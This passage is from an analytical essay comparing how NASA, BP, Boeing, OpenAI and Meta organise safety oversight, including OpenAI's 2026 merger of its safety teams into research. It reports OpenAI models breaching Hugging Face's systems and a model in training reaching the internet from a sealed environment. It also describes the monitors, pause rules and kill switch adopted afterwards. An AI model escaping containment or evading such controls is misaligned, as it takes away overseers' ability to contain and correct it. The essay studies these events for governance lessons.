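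FAA (2020) proposed fines over conduct at Boeing's South Carolina plant, alleging that managers there interfered with the agency's representatives and that Boeing had organised their unit improperly. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) adds that managers allegedly threatened to replace people who did not inspect aircraft quickly enough, and refused to interview a well-qualified manager for promotion after the manager had reported the pressure. Such career threats can continue after a change in reporting line if the same managers still influence promotions.

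An expert panel created by Congress reviewed the reorganised company, drawing on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. The panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, February 2024), concludes that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings Boeing used to decide whom to furlough. Some of the representatives also doubted that they could report problems without suffering for it. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

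Pressure also came from people outside the chain of command. In 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one incident, a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule. A new reporting line does not stop colleagues from applying such pressure, though it may make refusing safer. OpenAI has also changed its safety staff's reporting line, and Boeing's experience suggests that such a change is less effective if launch managers still influence their pay.

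The table compares the cases. BP's entries are the least certain because they partly rely on what the company chose to fix.

| Case | Reporting line | Budget and pay | Information | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2003 | Blurred, because one official also served the programme | Missing | Missing, because safety staff could not do their own analysis | Headquarters signed launch certificates but could not check them properly |
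| BP, before the 2010 change | A central safety chief existed | Unclear | Weak, because leaders had relied on injury rates before Texas City | Apparently missing inside business units |
| Boeing, before the 2019 change | Missing | Missing | Representatives had some, but did not always pass it to the FAA | Present on paper |
| Boeing, after the 2019 change | Much improved | Managers could still affect pay and furloughs | Uncertain, because some staff feared reporting problems | Present on paper |

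Every case involved a problem with information, even when someone had the formal power to refuse. This fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, since a person who cannot judge a proposal usually approves it. The Boeing representative who raised concerns in 2016, by contrast, knew something was wrong but depended on the company for pay and promotion.

### Testing the lesson from accidents

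Accident inquiries start with a disaster and look for its causes. If investigators find that safety staff depended on the programme, they may blame the accident on that, although many organisations with the same arrangement never have a disaster. Between the two shuttle accidents, NASA flew 87 successful missions with safety staff who depended on its programmes. To judge how much independence helps, researchers also need to study organisations that did not have accidents.

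The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three successful programmes, two of them run by the US Navy. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The other Navy programme, which certifies submarines against flooding, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Both Navy programmes kept authority over technical requirements separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

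The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch and has no cost or schedule to protect. The Air Force's rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These figures come from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and the investigators did not adjust for differences between the rockets. They also chose all three programmes because the programmes were successful, which creates the opposite bias to studying only accidents.

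The British study *Superior safety performance* (Cameron, Hare and Duff, 2007) provides a broader comparison, though of much smaller accidents. It uses a year of accident data from 101 construction contractors with more than 200,000 site workers in total. The 28 contractors where at least one member of the safety staff could give orders averaged 745 reportable accidents per 100,000 workers. The other 73, whose safety staff could only give advice, averaged 1,909. The difference was statistically significant, and it seems to support giving safety staff the power to give orders.

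But larger contractors had far fewer accidents for their size. Firms with annual revenue above £100 million averaged 618, compared with 2,443 for those below £25 million. Cameron and colleagues did not report whether authority still had an effect after allowing for size. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 28 firms had been the largest in the sample, meaning all 23 with revenue above £100 million and five typical firms from the next group down. They would have averaged about 710 accidents, and the remaining firms about 1,920, even if authority had made no difference. In reality, the 28 were probably not all the largest firms, but size could explain much or even all of the gap.

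The same study suggests that safety staff may be less effective when they come from outside the company. Contractors that relied only on outside consultants averaged 3,168 accidents, compared with 1,274 for those with only internal safety staff. Among firms with revenue below £25 million, the averages were 3,591 and 2,127, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Consultants also spent only about two days a month with a client, so lack of time may explain the higher averages as much as their being outsiders does.

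Seniority also makes the result on authority harder to interpret. At every contractor where safety staff could give orders, the people with full authority held senior positions. They may have succeeded because top management listened to them, or because firms that promote safety staff also take safety seriously in other ways. In *An analysis of safety advisor roles and site safety performance*, a journal article based on data from the same number of contractors, Cameron, Hare and Duff (2013) concluded that what safety staff do matters more than how many a firm employs.

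The study counted ordinary injuries, the same measure BP wrongly relied on. A safety officer who can order a worker to wear a harness will prevent some falls, but that is little evidence that the officer could recognise a flaw in a refinery's design. An AI developer should be even more cautious about applying these results to a rare catastrophe.

### Independent reviewers can miss things too

Some very independent reviewers have given false reassurance. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and the panel was technically independent of NASA. In November 1996, the panel reviewed the new shuttle contract and concluded that the effort to streamline the programme had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that the desire to cut costs was weakening the programme's control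 of risk. The contract's damage was not yet obvious in 1996 because experienced engineers left over time and NASA grew dependent on the contractor gradually.

The FAA is also separate from Boeing and can ground its aircraft. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight, though nobody was seriously injured. Michigan Public (2025) reports that federal accident investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits. The FAA had formal independence and power, but its auditors failed to find out what was happening in the factory.

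In early briefings, NASA officials told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. This would have reassured a less thorough team, but after months of interviews and document checks, the investigators concluded that it was not true in practice. They had seven months, far longer than the outside researchers who examined OpenAI's Hugging Face breach.

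Adding checkers can also make an organisation harder to understand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and can interact in unexpected ways. NASA had several safety offices with overlapping duties, and no person or office in the shuttle programme's management was responsible for assessing the programme's total risk.

### Separate from the schedule, close to the work

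The Navy mostly avoids having to choose between independent staff and knowledgeable staff. The engineers who set technical requirements for its reactors understand the reactors in detail but do not have to meet cost or schedule targets. Senior headquarters staff regularly take positions in the field, and the director serves for at least eight years. The technical authority is itself responsible for safety, so it cannot leave safety to a separate office that inspects its work afterwards.

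At the invented company, a comparable biosecurity team would write the standard for a valid biology test and decide whether the high score counts as a warning. Only that team could grant an exception. Its members could still sit with the training team and read the raw scores as they arrived, provided that someone outside the model programme set their pay and supplied their computing time, to protect their judgement. They would also need a way to compare notes with each other, so that they did not gradually adopt the training team's view of every doubtful result.

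The company would also need to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger, and managers carried on because the engineers could not. If the invented company required a safety case, as Google DeepMind does for its most dangerous models, three conflicting biology scores would probably delay the launch. The biosecurity team's independence would matter much less if the company launched whenever the team failed to prove the model was dangerous.

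AI developers would find parts of the Navy's approach hard to copy. The Navy does not compete for customers, and it has spent decades learning how its reactors fail. The Navy's eight-year term is longer than Anthropic has existed. The people best able to set a standard for a new model may also be training it, so a company might have to move some of its best researchers off training, at least for a while.

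Even if safety staff are independent of a programme, the people above the programme can still put pressure on them. NASA's shuttle managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station on time. Headquarters also wanted to meet that deadline, so paying safety staff from headquarters would not have removed it. At an AI developer, the chief executive may set both the launch date and the safety budget. Boeing's joint reporting line to a committee of directors is one response, but it only helps if the directors hear about a dispute early enough to stop the launch.

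## What happened when OpenAI and Meta moved the work

After disasters at both organizations, NASA's investigators and Boeing's directors wanted safety staff to be more separate from the managers they checked. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did the opposite by putting its safety staff in the same chain of command as the researchers who train its models. Meta had already gone further with its social media products, giving product teams many of the risk decisions that specialist reviewers used to make. These two changes are the closest AI companies have come to testing the arguments for line teams and for dedicated safety staff, though neither company intended them as tests.

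### OpenAI's specialist teams, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes it as working alongside two existing groups. Safety Systems looked after current products such as ChatGPT, and Superalignment worked on future models more intelligent than people. Preparedness tested the newest models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and weapons, personalised persuasion, and the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. It reported the results to the Safety Advisory Group and to the company's leaders. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the chief executive would make the everyday decisions and the board could veto them.

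At OpenAI, dedicated safety staff initially did the analysis and executives gave the approvals. The team soon lost its founding head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company moved him to another research job. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down the following spring to become, as he put it, an "intern" on a healthcare team.

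Superalignment had closed by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Leike had been arguing with the company's leaders for some time, so his account gives only one side. It still shows a weakness in the protected budgets that supporters of safety departments recommend, because a promised share of computing power does little good if nobody outside management can enforce it.

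More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Kokotajlo had himself resigned because he lost confidence in the company, and his count does not show which work stopped.

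OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not explain what would happen to the other staff. In early 2026, OpenAI closed another group, mission alignment. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the group's former head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August.

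Counting the teams OpenAI closed can exaggerate the harm to the work its safety framework required. Superalignment did long-term research, and the readiness and mission teams mostly gave advice. The most relevant team here is Preparedness, which ran the tests that launch decisions depended on.

The preparedness team's position was already unclear in 2025. In a February statement for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team, separate teams for safety and alignment research, and platform safety teams that watched for misuse and passed on what they learned. About two months later, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The company had made the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, responsible for all governance of that work. In early 2026 OpenAI hired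 a new head of preparedness, who was still in the post in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

### July 2026: safety staff join the research organisation

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. He had held the job for two years, and it covered both the alignment of models and the tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had just reorganised the staff he led. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises reporting by Wired, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, and her new post was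 vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

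Safety staff, including the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, have often asked for the same thing. A safety lead inside the research organisation is more likely to hear about a training run while colleagues are still planning it. A manager in charge of both groups can also quickly settle an argument over computing time, which nobody seems to have done for Leike's team.

Critics objected to the chain of command. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter by aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain's testers want three more weeks and the researchers want to continue, the dispute goes to executives who are responsible for the researchers' progress. The newsletter also says Chen's remark about faster training deserves careful reading. Shorter release cycles make coordination harder and put more pressure on anyone who wants a delay, but the merger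 helps only with the coordination.

The merger affected some parts of the safety staff's independence more than others. It weakened their separate reporting line and gave research leaders more influence over safety budgets. It probably also gave them better information, and poor information was a problem in every disaster in the previous section. Their formal power to stop a launch hardly changed, because leadership could already overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

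The comparison with NASA is also less exact because the shuttle programme's managers had launch dates to meet, whereas Glaese had been running OpenAI's alignment research. The same specialists kept doing the tests under a different boss, and no product team took over their work. The reorganisation therefore tests the change in reporting line, and only indirectly the case for line responsibility.

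Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Repeated moves are disruptive even if the final arrangement is good. At Eastern University, the health physicists' influence rested on years of contact with the same laboratories. Agarwal also left OpenAI in July, Axios reports, so within a few weeks the company lost both its head of safety systems and a former chair of the group that advises on launches.

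### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

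The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest:

| Question | Press accounts | OpenAI's reply | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do different senior people lead on biology and cybersecurity? | Yes, within existing teams | Yes, and another leads on AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No, OpenAI closed it at the end of July | Yes | No |
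| Who sees all the risks together? | No single team, in Constantin's view | The leaders all report to Jain | Partly |
| Did people lose their jobs? | Accounts differ | The statement does not address this | Unclear |

Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to staff cuts. Both summarise the Financial Times, and both report that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of an initial public offering. Engadget adds that Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

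Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a team. Three subject leaders with the same boss could be a team, or just three people in different groups who share a manager. OpenAI had said more than a year earlier that several teams shared the preparedness work. If so, less of a separate team remained in July 2026 than either the reports of its disbanding or OpenAI's denial implied.

Knowing the team's name is less useful than it would be to know whether the subject leaders still meet to compare results, whether they have their own budget, and what the head of preparedness hired earlier in the year now does. OpenAI's statement did not mention that person.

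Someone also has to compare risks across subjects. A model slightly below the company's alert level in both biology and hacking might help an intruder steal research on a dangerous virus, and the leaders for those two subjects might not notice. Jain can combine their findings, but she also runs the rest of safety. In the invented company, a biology leader worried about the one high score would tell the head of safety, who would tell the vice president, who would tell the chief research officer. If each of them shortened the message, the chief research officer might hear only that the results were "broadly below threshold".

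On the other hand, having a leader for each subject makes it clear who is responsible for it, which most published frameworks fail to do. A biology leader who works among researchers could also catch a weak test early. The arrangement both sides describe therefore has advantages, provided that these leaders have enough authority and someone has time to look at all the subjects together.

### Pauses and stricter rules

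OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. The warning signs dated from May, before the merger, so the new structure did not cause the incident. OpenAI's response is better evidence about the new structure, because Glaese and Jain were in charge of safety by then.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported on 25 July that outside experts thought the models might have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt. OpenAI's framework calls this level Critical and requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

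On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. The company said it would slow development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra projects would stay paused until engineers had moved them into more secure environments, and safety and alignment projects would move first.

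OpenAI had previously monitored only the training and internal use it considered most dangerous. It now required monitoring whenever models at or above the level of Sol, another of its recent models, used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

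If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of NASA's approach to Columbia. Researchers share the decision with the safety and security teams.

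The rule was soon tested on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives OpenAI's timings. The monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only about two and a half hours after that. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute limit by roughly two hours.

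That was still much faster than the company's response to the warning signs in May. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October to investigate. When it resumed, it cut those models off from the internet during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

During the pause, OpenAI proposed a broader change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September). Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. Researchers would then have to explain why a run is safe while they could still change it.

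On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach divides a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's summary.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in a sealed environment | Isolation and monitoring | Not applicable |
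| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, misuse filters and later investigation of suspicious use | Further safety tests, a review of alarms from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

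If the hypothetical company had reviewed its model before using it internally, it would not have used it untested for five weeks. OpenAI calls the start of internal use a major change in risk, because a model outside the sealed environment can affect the company's own systems.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" means that some decisions might never reach the advisory group. The group has a clearer role in disclosing incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, and if colleagues disagree, the group decides.

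OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop models used in research within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it can stop a model even if the researcher's program has no stop function. Safety staff therefore rely less on researchers' cooperation to stop work. The system's value will depend on who may give the order and whether they must first persuade a research manager.

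### Whether the merged structure is working

Supporters of the merger can point out that these measures needed the research organisation's help. Safety staff could not have moved hundreds of experiments to new environments alone. Research leaders accepted long delays and gave up a good deal of computing power, concessions that a separate safety department might have spent those weeks arguing for. This fits Chen's prediction that closer integration would give safety more influence.

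But a separate department might have achieved the same thing after such an embarrassing failure. With lawmakers and competitors watching, OpenAI's leaders had strong reasons to act however the company organised its safety work. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company also said the new measures were part of a general tightening as models grew more capable, not only a response to Hugging Face. Anthropic, whose safety work is organised differently, also delayed its next large training run that autumn, so the pauses are weak evidence for either structure.

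It is also unclear who wanted them. The August announcement describes what "we" decided, and does not show whether Jain, Glaese, Chen, Altman or the advisory group pressed for a halt, or whether anyone objected. The merger's critics worry about cases where safety staff want to stop and research leaders do not. The public record contains no clear example of this under the new structure. Such disputes may be rare, or safety staff may lose them quietly, or they may have stopped raising objections.

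The last possibility became harder to dismiss in the autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with speaking out.

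The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the breach. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. In his account of the meeting, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Balesni denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

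Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher could mishandle them. The researchers could also be right that their dismissal discouraged colleagues from raising concerns, even if OpenAI acted in good faith. In their letter to the company's safety leaders and oversight bodies, they asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are doing. OpenAI replied that it agreed.

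If Korbak's account is accurate, the dismissal came from his own safety organisation, so moving safety staff away from research leaders would not by itself have protected him. Some of Boeing's representatives had a similar worry even after their reporting line changed.

### Meta's questionnaires

Meta moved a different kind of work, the review of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years, specialist reviewers had to approve these features before launch, considering whether a change might violate users' privacy, harm children or help spread false or violent material. Meta's settlements with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, also require it to carry out privacy reviews.

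In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, which would identify the project's risks and list requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but people would still review some projects, for example if they involved new risks or if the team asked for help.

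Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complex ones. The documents suggested a broader plan, as Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because most changes within a sensitive subject can be minor.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model similarly predicts that workers will neglect a task that is hard to measure when another of their tasks is easy to measure.

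The accuracy of the sorting matters more than the 90% figure. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 20 carry a serious risk, and sends 100 to human reviewers. If the questionnaire catches 95% of the serious cases, reviewers see 19 of the 20. If hurried or optimistic answers reduce that to 70%, six serious cases launch without review by anyone outside the product team.

Automation can also improve the remaining reviews. If the same reviewers read 100 proposals rather than 1,000, they can spend ten times as long on each and may notice things they used to miss. But that benefit depends on keeping the reviewers. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because it was moving from manual to automated reviews, according to a memo reported by Business Insider. If the company in the example above cut half its reviewers, the rest would still have five times as long for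 each proposal as before, but the company would have fewer people who understand the subject well enough to improve the questionnaire.

At the invented company, a questionnaire might ask whether the misuse filter covers every route to the model. The safeguards team would have answered yes in good faith, because it did not know about the business customers' route. A product engineer would probably have known the right answer, which supports Meta's decision to question the people who build the product. But a product engineer asked whether the biology test was valid might wrongly answer yes, and an AI system relying on that answer would have no basis for flagging the error.

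Catastrophic risks from Meta's most capable models come under a separate framework, so we can learn little about them from Meta's changes. Most product updates are small and reversible, and the company can learn from thousands of them. Automation is better suited to reviewing these updates than to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What else changed at the same time

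It will be hard to tell whether reorganising made OpenAI safer, because the company changed its safety leadership, monitoring and security rules within about six weeks, while preparing a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. European regulators also gained new powers over AI developers on 2 August. A fall in incidents at OpenAI in 2027 could result from any of these changes, while a rise might result from the new structure or from more capable models being harder to contain.

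The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a company that monitors less can report fewer incidents just because it finds fewer. OpenAI now monitors more of its research, looks for incidents without waiting for employees to report them, and publishes some of what it finds. It could therefore report more problems while becoming safer.

Meta also changed several things at once. It gave product teams more responsibility, replaced human decisions with automated ones and later cut specialist jobs. If harmful features got through more often, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was poor answers from product teams, errors by the AI system, or too few reviewers to catch the difficult cases. A failure at Meta would not prove that making product teams responsible doesn't work, because a company could do that and still have a person read every answer.

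In both cases, outsiders mostly see announcements, leaked memos and accounts from former employees. Former employees know things the public does not, but those who speak publicly are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay silent. Companies describe the launches they delayed, but rarely the ones safety staff wanted to delay and could not. More useful evidence would include how often safety staff asked for more time, how often they got it, and how long a bad test result took to reach someone who could act on it.

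A little of this information may become available. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Transluce, one of its outside assessors, intend to begin a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how alignment test results inform decisions to release models, the part of the process outsiders have been least able to see.
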